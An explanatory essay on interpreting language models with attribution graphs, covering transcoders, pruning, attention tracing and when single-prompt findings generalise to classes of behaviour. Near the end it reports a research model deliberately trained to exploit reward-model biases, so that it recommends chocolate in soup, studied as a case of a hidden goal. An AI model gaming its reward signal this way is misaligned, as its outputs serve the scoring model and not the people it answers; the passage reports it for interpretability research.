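# Generalizing from single-prompt attribution graphs to claims about classes of behaviour

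## What an attribution graph says about one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps by which a language model turned one input into one output. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in its current form in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the procedure and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time of the papers. The main case studies all concern that model.

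Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, but readers often draw general conclusions from these graphs, such as that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance or that it finds a state's capital by first working out the state. Whether such a conclusion follows depends on what the graph contains and how much of it would change with a different prompt. Both depend on how researchers build the graph.

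### Tokens, layers and features

Language models process text as tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and produce one new token at a time. For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use artificial neurons to process information within one position, while attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with two separable parts. The QK circuit computes how strongly one position should draw on another, which gives the head's attention pattern, and the OV circuit determines what information moves between them.

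Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers attribute this in part to superposition, the tendency of models to represent more concepts than they have neurons. They therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that are active on few inputs and often match a concept people can name. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages of text on which it is most active and checks which output tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong even in simple addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could later check each feature against every possible sum. They at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

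To find features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The activations of the features at a given layer are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

where x is the residual stream at that layer, W_enc is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU is a function that returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of an MLP layer's output is the sum of what all features at that layer and below write to it. Training minimises two quantities together: the squared difference between these estimates and the true MLP outputs, and a penalty that grows with the features' activity. The penalty keeps the features sparse, so that only a few are active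 at any token.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The best-known findings come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and a higher error of 21.7%.

Letting features write across layers makes graphs shorter but can make them less faithful to the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with an ordinary transcoder at each layer contains a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into features at the first layer. It also hides a loop visible in the longer graph, in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself contains that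 loop, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of the original model's MLP outputs and runs the attention layers as usual. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and can compound. Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model's most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of test prompts. The team sampled these prompts at random from an open dataset of pretraining-style text and kept only those for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure therefore doesn't cover easy continuations, on which agreement would mean little, or prompts that the original model got wrong.

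A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining a particular output, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. At every MLP layer, they add the difference between the true output and the transcoder's estimate as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the denominators of the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream, at the values observed on that prompt. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the resulting model "behaves identically to the original model, but only on the given input".

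The replacement model matches the original model's output on the prompt exactly because error terms make up whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the features carry out the same steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Only changing a feature's activity in the original model can show how closely the two models' responses agree.

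### Nodes, edges and sums

The attribution graph is a graph of the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two features. The virtual weight sums the contributions of all linear paths from the source's output to the target's input, either directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. Each head's contribution scales with its attention weight on this prompt.

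Because every other nonlinearity is frozen, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one source has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target, and a second has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of −0.25. The edges are then 2 and −0.5, and the target's input is 1.5. If that exceeds its threshold, the target is active at 1.5. Researchers can work backwards from the output token, identifying the earlier features that account for each feature, until they reach the prompt's tokens or an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace them back further.

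In a small example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an organisation that does not exist, and the model continued with "DAG". The graph explains that single output token. Its three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for putting its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then the output. Features for being inside an acronym also push towards the answer. To check the paths, the team flipped the sign of a word's features in the original model, which weakened the matching first-letter features. Flipping the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_".

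The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the answer depends on the "N" already being in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by steering attention, which the method does not explain.

### Pruning and supernodes

The acronym story is much simpler than the graph it comes from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune. The procedure takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. It then adds up the strength of all paths, of any length, from each node to the output. With the default settings it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, followed by the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Typically the number of nodes falls about tenfold,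 while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. The effect is visible on another acronym prompt, for which they pruned the same graph at four settings:

| Pruning threshold | Completeness score | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features that play the same role into supernodes. For example, three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but researchers merge them because all that matters for the acronym is that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the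 effects of interventions, which guards against fitting them to the results.

Researchers group features into supernodes by hand, based on the shared facet that matters on a given prompt. A different subset of related features may be active on the next prompt, so the grouping may not generalise. The simplified diagrams in the papers also leave out parts that researchers find uninteresting but the model may need, such as features for "this is a math problem" on an arithmetic prompt. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

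### Why the graph belongs to one prompt

Changing one word of the prompt changes which features are active, and only active features appear in the graph. The error terms also change, because each is the difference between the transcoder's estimate and the true value on one input. Attention patterns change too, which changes every virtual weight that runs through an attention head. Only the part of a virtual weight that runs directly along the residual stream stays the same across prompts, so it serves as a starting point for global weights, which estimate how features connect in general.

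Researchers have also applied the method to models other than language models, where the restriction can be even tighter. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators that remove noise step by step. It fixes the prompt, one denoising step and one target feature before building its local replacement model.

In a joint review of replications by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Similarly, a log of one run of a program records the instructions that ran on that input, but not the branches it skipped.

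### How much of the computation a graph captures

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through features all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the largest cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. So almost two fifths of the influence on "telephone" starts from error nodes, which the graph does not explain. With a separate transcoder at each layer, completeness is nearly the same at 0.78, but replacement drops to 0.37.

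These scores also depend on how many features the transcoder may use. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on the same 100 prompts and found that the one with the worst reconstruction error came second on the replacement score, because it had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for a competing design. A better score can therefore be due more to a higher limit on active features than to a more accurate imitation.

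On unusual text, the features may capture almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, with the letters scrambled and the capitals misplaced, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

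### What the graph leaves out

Frozen attention is the larger gap. An attribution graph shows what information attention heads carried from one position to another, but not why they attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the heads picked out that word and no other. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

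An attribution graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, although a model's answer may depend on a feature being suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so by default they do not appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at the features active on at least one prompt of each pair, so explaining a single prompt required a second one.

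### Tracing attention

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in part of the missing account of attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the position that looks (the query) and at the position it looks to (the key). Once researchers break each side into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature, and they can list the pairs that contributed most. The team also computed how much of each edge in a graph each head carried. Because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, they switched to sparse autoencoders, networks that break the residual stream itself into features, at every layer, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. With this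 change, attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, which, they warn, may tie the results even more closely to the specific prompt.

For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carry the name across respond partly to name tokens in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle feature inside those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the right option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. It remains unclear how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes prevent tracing them further back.

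Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases strong inputs came from rather generic features on the word "banana", but one set of attention heads carried them for matching statements and another for mismatched ones. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the input to those heads flipped the answer. A graph with frozen attention could not have revealed this, because the deciding step is where the heads attend. The method used here explains a head's score for each position but not the competition between positions that settles the final attention pattern. Researchers also have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

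Other groups have replaced attention layers as well as MLP layers with sparse, interpretable parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, and combined it with a transcoder on a two-layer model. This produced a clear graph of the "Aunt Sally" kind of copying but little else of interest, which the paper attributes to the limits of such a small model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reported that by April 2026 anyone could generate graphs with attention nodes for the open model Qwen3-1.7B on the public website Neuronpedia. These graphs include the feature pairs that account for where each node attends.

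*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further until its attention is sparse. In the retrained GPT-2, explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model and don't establish whether the original works the same way.

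*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes circuit tracing as a method that freezes the original model's attention and produces a graph specific to one prompt. Graphs that also explain attention are just as local. Kamath and colleagues name each head after the role it plays on the prompt at hand and do not expect it to play only that role on a broader range of text. To find a head's other roles, researchers have to examine it on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for viewing a head's activity across the full range of data.

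## What a general claim needs beyond one traced prompt

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". In the attribution graph for that word, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The general claim that "the model plans its rhymes" also covers every poem that nobody has traced, so reaching it from this graph requires several separate inferences.

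Suppose a researcher is studying a behaviour class that consists of all requests for English couplets, and writes 100 of them, each supplying the first line. One first line ends in "stone", and the model ends its own line with "alone". The researcher traces that word and finds an "alone" feature active on the line break, which suggests planning, meaning that the model had the rhyme in mind before it wrote its line. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model writes its line word by word and chooses a rhyme only at the end.

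### From the graph to the class

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researcher first has to infer that the original model works the same way on the "stone" prompt. The two models' outputs match exactly, but this does not show that they work the same way, so the researcher has to intervene on the original model. If planning explains the rhyme, suppressing the "alone" feature on the line break should make the line end in another word. If it does, the result supports the graph's account of this prompt only.

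The next inference is from the prompt to its variants, such as the same request in different words or with another first line. On a variant, the model might reuse the same components, use them differently or rely on other components. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested these possibilities on a well-studied circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. On altered prompts, the model reused all the circuit's components and mechanisms and only added input edges. A further mechanism, which the paper calls S2 Hacking, let the circuit work even on variants where the algorithm that researchers had attributed to it should have failed.

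This result is encouraging, but it does not carry over directly to attribution graphs. Researchers identified the GPT-2 circuit from a family of prompts, and its components are attention heads, which are active on every input. An attribution graph comes from one prompt and consists of much narrower features, which can easily be inactive on another prompt.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott argues that the field lacks a coherent theory of when mechanistic claims generalise. His concern is with claims that pass from one model to another. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five respects in which circuits in two models can correspond:

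- functional: disabling them changes behaviour in similar ways
- developmental: they arise at similar points in training
- positional: they sit at similar depths in the model
- relational: they have a similar internal structure and similar links to other components
- configurational: they share more basic properties, such as their position in the space of weights

Two prompts given to the same model share its training history and weights, so the developmental and configurational criteria cannot distinguish the mechanisms behind them. The functional and relational criteria can, and they may give different results. For example, if suppressing a planned word changes the rhyme on both the "stone" prompt and a variant, the mechanisms match functionally. But they do not match relationally if the planned word comes from the sound of the first line on the "stone" prompt and from the poem's subject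 on the variant.

The last step is to generalize from the variants to the class. Ten variants of the "stone" prompt may all share its length, theme and easy rhyme, while the class also includes comic verse and first lines that end in words with almost no rhymes. Success on the variants shows that the mechanism still works under the changes the researcher thought of making. A claim about the class needs prompts from across the class, and how the researcher picks them matters as much as how many there are.

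### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the researcher now traces and perturbs all 100 prompts, with these invented results:

| First line ends in | Planning | Improvisation | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a word with many rhymes | 50 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| a word with few rhymes | 5 | 26 | 9 | 40 |
| All prompts | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

"Unclear" covers graphs that consist mostly of error nodes and interventions with mixed results.

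An existence claim needs one well-tested case. The "stone" prompt and a successful intervention were enough to show that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, and the 30 improvised couplets don't weaken that conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues make this kind of claim when they call their case studies "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it.

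A prevalence claim needs a count over a set of prompts that represents the class, and it has to account for unclear cases. In the invented set, the share of planned rhymes is between 55% and 70%, depending on how many of the 15 unclear couplets were planned. Lindsey and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with real poems. They found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, and they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the rest or their transcoder had missed the features.

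The claim that planning is the only mechanism is much harder to support. The 30 improvised couplets refute it for the class, and the 55 planned ones don't show that it holds even among them, because improvisation may have contributed there too. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work in almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features also push towards that answer. To show that planning alone produces a rhyme, the researcher would have to disable it and find that the model no longer rhymes. A graph showing only the planning path would not be enough, because a second route could run through error nodes or changes in attention.

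Predicting behaviour on unseen prompts requires a rule stated before the test. From the table, the researcher might propose that the model plans when the first line ends in a word with many rhymes and otherwise improvises. The same 100 prompts cannot test this rule because the researcher derived it from them. A fair test uses new prompts, including first lines for which the rule predicts improvisation. The rule's predictions are more informative than the prevalence figure, because someone who knows only that the model plans 55% of its couplets can say very little about the next one.

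### Invariance

Philosophers of science have asked similar questions about other fields. Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) starts from a puzzle about disciplines such as biology, psychology and economics. Most generalisations in these disciplines have exceptions and hold only in limited domains, yet they seem to explain things. This conflicts with a common view that to explain something is to bring it under a law, and that laws have no exceptions.

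Woodward's answer is that a generalisation can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it describes how one variable changes with another and continues to hold under interventions. He defines an intervention on a variable X, made to test whether X causes Y, by four conditions:

- The intervention changes X, and the change is entirely due to it.
- According to the generalisation being tested, this change in X changes Y.
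- The intervention affects Y only through X, if at all.
- The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y.

He illustrates this with a barometer. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm. Changing the reading by changing the pressure also changes the weather, but this does not show that readings cause storms. Nailing the dial at positions set by a random number generator removes the link between reading and storm, which shows that the reading does not cause storms.

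In the couplet example, X is the activity of the "alone" feature on the line break and Y is the last word of the second line. Suppressing the feature is a fair test only if it affects the last word through the plan. An intervention strong enough to disrupt the whole line could also change the last word, but it would violate the third condition and reveal little about planning.

Woodward's invariance comes in degrees, so a relation can be invariant within one domain and have exceptions outside it. The improvised couplets therefore don't undermine the explanation of "alone", but they do show that the claim "the model plans its rhymes" needs a stated range. In the researcher's rule, that range is first lines that end in words with many rhymes.

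The range of a general claim can depend on conditions that a single case does not reveal. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a society in which racism creates a link between a person's genes and whether she can read. The link is real but would vanish without the racism, and studying that person alone would not show this. Similarly, the mechanism traced in one couplet might depend on something the researcher never varied, such as the layout of the request.

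The value of stating a claim's range depends on what people want from an explanation. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that philosophers who praise stable generalisations have treated two virtues, breadth and guidance, as one. In the couplet example, restricting the claim to words with many rhymes reduces its breadth, since it covers fewer poems, but gives more guidance because readers know where to expect planning and where not to.

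### The extrapolator's circle

On Woodward's account, a causal claim has a range, but finding that range still seems to require testing cases across it, which researchers often can't do. For example, they study rats because they cannot ethically run the same experiments on people, and then have to decide whether the result also holds for people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

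The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because the less they know about two cases, the fewer differences they can name. A researcher who has traced only the "stone" prompt is in this position. The graph contains no information about other couplets, so it gives no reason to think they work differently.

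The obvious improvement is to require evidence that the studied case and the target are alike in causally relevant ways. This leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, because judging that they are alike seems to require knowing the causal relation in the target, and anyone who already knew that would not need to extrapolate. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, adds that an account of extrapolation must also explain how it can be justified when the studied animal and the target differ in relevant ways.

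Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole causal chain in the studied case, but compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely to appear. Trott describes Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but not, as far as experiments showed, in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins have a higher risk of cancer, but that correlation could have had another cause. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise them. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second, mice detoxified aflatoxins very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude, without a trial on people, that rats were the better guide to humans.

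The circle is less of a problem for language models than for medicine, because researchers can trace any prompt they can write down. The main obstacle is time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours, and validation can take longer. At that rate, reading all 100 couplet graphs would take 100 to 200 hours before any interventions. But for prompts that nobody has written yet, the problem is as serious as it is in medicine.

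Comparative process tracing is a way to check the couplets with less work. For each one, the researcher could look only at the line break, see whether a feature for a rhyming word is active there and suppress it. Checking whether the second line rhymes would not help, because the model rhymes whether it plans or improvises. The weakness is that the researcher has to choose the right stage to check, and bases that choice on the "stone" graph. If the model planned some rhymes on a comma halfway through its line, a check at the line break would wrongly count those couplets as improvised.

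### One patient or many

Neuropsychologists infer how the undamaged mind works from the ways brain damage impairs people's abilities, and they have argued about whether a single case can support a general claim. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying patients one at a time. No two patients have exactly the same damage, so the average of a group may describe none of its members.

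Caramazza had to make assumptions to draw conclusions about everyone from one patient. One is universality, that all patients had the same cognitive system before their injuries. Another is transparency, that the patient's performance reflects the normal system without the damaged part, and not a new system that formed after the injury. In circuit tracing, the counterpart of universality is that all prompts run through the same model. The counterpart of transparency is mechanistic faithfulness, since researchers use the behaviour of an altered system, the local replacement model, to draw conclusions about the original.

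Caramazza's worry about averages applies to the couplets. A graph averaged over the whole set would show some planning and some improvisation, which would misdescribe every couplet that relied on only one of them. This is a good reason to trace prompts separately before pooling the graphs.

His critics denied that only single patients can support such inferences. Robertson et al. (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, argued that group designs are the best way to study whether the mind consists of separate modules. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, thought researchers should ask how best to form abstractions that matter for a theory of the mind, instead of arguing about whether to study groups or single cases.

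Part of this dispute depends on the kind of claim being made. One patient who loses one ability and keeps another can show that the mind is able to separate the two. That is close to an existence claim, and the "stone" prompt supports one about the model, namely that it can plan a rhyme. A single prompt cannot show how often the model plans. The question of abstraction also arises for couplets. The planned word is "alone" on the "stone" prompt and might be "rain" on another, so the two graphs need not share a single planned-word feature. They show the same mechanism only if the researcher treats "feature for a planned rhyme" as one kind of thing, and no individual graph can settle whether to do so.

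### The same weights

Universality is an assumption that someone might reject for people, but it is literally true for prompts, because every prompt runs through the same weights. This is the best argument for generalising freely from one graph. Whatever carried out the plan on the "stone" prompt is still there when the model reads the next one. Training also has to fit an enormous range of text into a limited number of weights, which ought to favour mechanisms that work in many contexts. On this view, a planning mechanism that served only one couplet would be strange.

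The weights, however, are only part of what determines an edge, because activations and attention patterns change with the prompt. If each source reaches the target either directly or through one attention head, and if the normalisation steps are left aside, the total input to a feature t is

input(t) = Σ a(s) × d(s→t) + Σ a(s) × p(s→t) × o(s→t)

The first sum covers sources at the target's own token, and the second covers sources whose information an attention head carries to that token. The weights fix d, the strength of the direct connection, and o, the strength of the connection through the head at full attention. The prompt determines a, the source's activation, and p, the share of the head's attention that goes to the source's token.

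Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the "alone" feature has a threshold of 2 and two sources. A feature for "end of a line of verse" on the line break has an activation of 2 and a direct connection of 0.5. A feature for "rhymes with stone" on the last word of the first line has an activation of 4, and its connection through the head has a strength of 1. The same weights then give different results on three prompts:

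| Prompt | Direct input | Input through attention | Total | "Alone" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line ends in "stone" | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 3 | active |
| The same line after a long instruction, which draws attention away | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.4 | inactive |
| First line ends in "rain" | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0 × 0.5 × 1 = 0 | 1 | inactive |

With the same weights, the model may still write "alone" on the second prompt by improvising, and may plan another word through other features on the third. A researcher could reasonably call the third case the same kind of mechanism as the first.

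In real models, the active features can vary widely even when the output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. This is partly an effect of the transcoder, which can split one concept that the model uses into several narrower features. Two prompts may therefore share more of the model's computation than their graphs show, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they can detect a lower bound. So neither different features on two couplets nor shared weights can establish whether the model used the same mechanism for both.

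Looking at the weights directly is not enough either. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so some features have weights between them even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest direct connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. A large weight from "rhymes with stone" to "alone" would therefore be weak evidence that the model ever uses that connection.

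Because the model uses the same weights on every prompt, the local replacement model will have similar edges on another couplet if that couplet activates the same features to a similar degree and the attention heads attend to similar places. If the model plans on the "stone" prompt but not on a variant, the difference must come from the activations or the attention. An existence claim also applies beyond the traced prompt, since the mechanism remains available wherever its inputs occur. To find out how many couplets supply those inputs, the researcher still has to run the model on them.

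## How the choice of prompts can favour the story

Running the model on more couplets gives a fair count only if the couplets are chosen without regard to the results. The published case studies do not meet this condition. They are success cases, drawn from the quarter or so of prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight. They support claims that a mechanism exists, but Lindsey and colleagues call them "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

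Some kinds of prompt drop out more often than others. Graphs rarely help when the prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens, when it contains obscure names or garbled text for which the transcoder has no features, or when the answer copies an earlier word. They also work poorly when no single output token captures the reasoning.

Besides fixing their labels and groupings in advance, Lindsey and colleagues tried to run validation experiments only after picking a case study, so that the success of an intervention would not decide which prompts appeared in the paper. Both precautions strengthen the claim that a mechanism operates on the prompt shown, but neither shows how common the mechanism is. Readers also cannot tell from the order of the work how many case studies, if any, the team dropped because their interventions failed. The team did not formally preregister its hypotheses (record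 them before seeing the results) or carry out a blinded comparison.

### How unreadable graphs distort a count

In an invented example, a researcher traces 1,000 prompts from one behaviour class, and the mechanism of interest runs on 400 of them. The graph is readable for 200 of those 400 prompts but for only about 50 of the other 600, perhaps because the alternative mechanism relies on many weak features that the transcoder misses.

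| | Graph readable | Graph unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism runs | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Mechanism does not run | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| All prompts | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

A quarter of the graphs (250) are readable, which matches the success rate in the paper, and 200 of them show the mechanism. So a researcher who interpreted every readable graph correctly and reported all of them would estimate the mechanism's share at 80%, twice its true value.

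The distortion comes from the six-to-one ratio between the two readability rates. If the rates were equal, 40% of the readable graphs would show the mechanism, however few graphs were readable. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If graphs were readable on 10% of the prompts where the mechanism runs and on 35% of the others, a quarter would again be readable, but only 16% of those would show the mechanism. The overall success rate is therefore not enough to determine the size or direction of the bias.

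A researcher who doesn't know why some graphs are unreadable can only set limits on how often the mechanism runs. In the table, its share of prompts is between 20%, if it runs on none of the 750 prompts with unreadable graphs, and 95%, if it runs on all of them.

Choosing examples for publication adds another filter. If three graphs were drawn at random from the 250 readable ones, all three would show the mechanism about 51% of the time. If three prompts were drawn at random from the full set and interpreted perfectly, all three would show it 6% of the time. A researcher who picks graphs because they show the mechanism can publish three that do, even if it runs on only 2% of the class.

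### What a random sample would support

Three cases out of three would be weak evidence about the whole class even if the researcher had drawn them at random. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares reasonably compatible with the count, runs from 0.29 to 1. The lower end is the share p at which three successes in three draws would have a probability of only 2.5% (p³ = 0.025). Ten out of ten gives 0.69 to 1, and 97 out of 100 gives about 0.91 to 0.99.

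These intervals do not apply to hand-picked prompts. The calculation assumes that the researcher drew each prompt independently from the class, without regard to the result. If the researcher picks prompts because they succeed, three successes out of three are certain whatever the true share is, so the count carries no information about that share.

Collecting more readable graphs does not solve the problem. In the invented example, about 80 of a random sample of 100 readable graphs would show the mechanism, giving an interval of 0.71 to 0.87. That interval is correct for readable graphs but excludes the true share for the class, 0.40. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 0.80.

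A random draw also represents only the list it comes from. If one person wrote all the couplet requests, the interval covers only requests that person would think to write, which may not include comic verse or difficult rhymes.

### Choices in reading a graph

After choosing a prompt, the researcher still makes several decisions that can favour one account of the model's behaviour, including which output token to explain, since each graph traces only one. In the poem about the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues traced the last word of the line and the earlier word "like", and found that the same planned-word features influenced both. A researcher who traced only the last word would not know whether the plan had shaped the rest of the line. Tracing several words and publishing only the one with the clearest planning path would overstate how much planning there was.

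The pruning threshold determines which weaker paths remain visible. In addition to the standard procedure, Lindsey and colleagues tagged key nodes by hand so that pruning would not remove them. This makes the graphs easier to explore, but a node may appear in a published graph without having passed the threshold.

The researcher decides which of the remaining paths to write about. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and general recipe features contributed more. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The paper reports both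 paths. An account that mentioned only the bias features would have been a neater story about a hidden goal, with a successful intervention to support it.

The choice of labels can also favour the story. In the graph for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues argue that its legal meaning matters little on this prompt, which is plausible, but the label "Texas" also fits the two-step account better than a fuller label would.

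Grouping features into supernodes can compound this. Suppose the graph for the "stone" couplet contains a feature that is active on text about loneliness and also promotes the word "alone". The feature supports the planning account if the researcher puts it in a supernode called "planned rhyme", but a different account if they put it in one called "theme of the poem". Fixing the groups before the interventions prevents the researcher from moving the feature afterwards, but they can still choose the more convenient group at the start.

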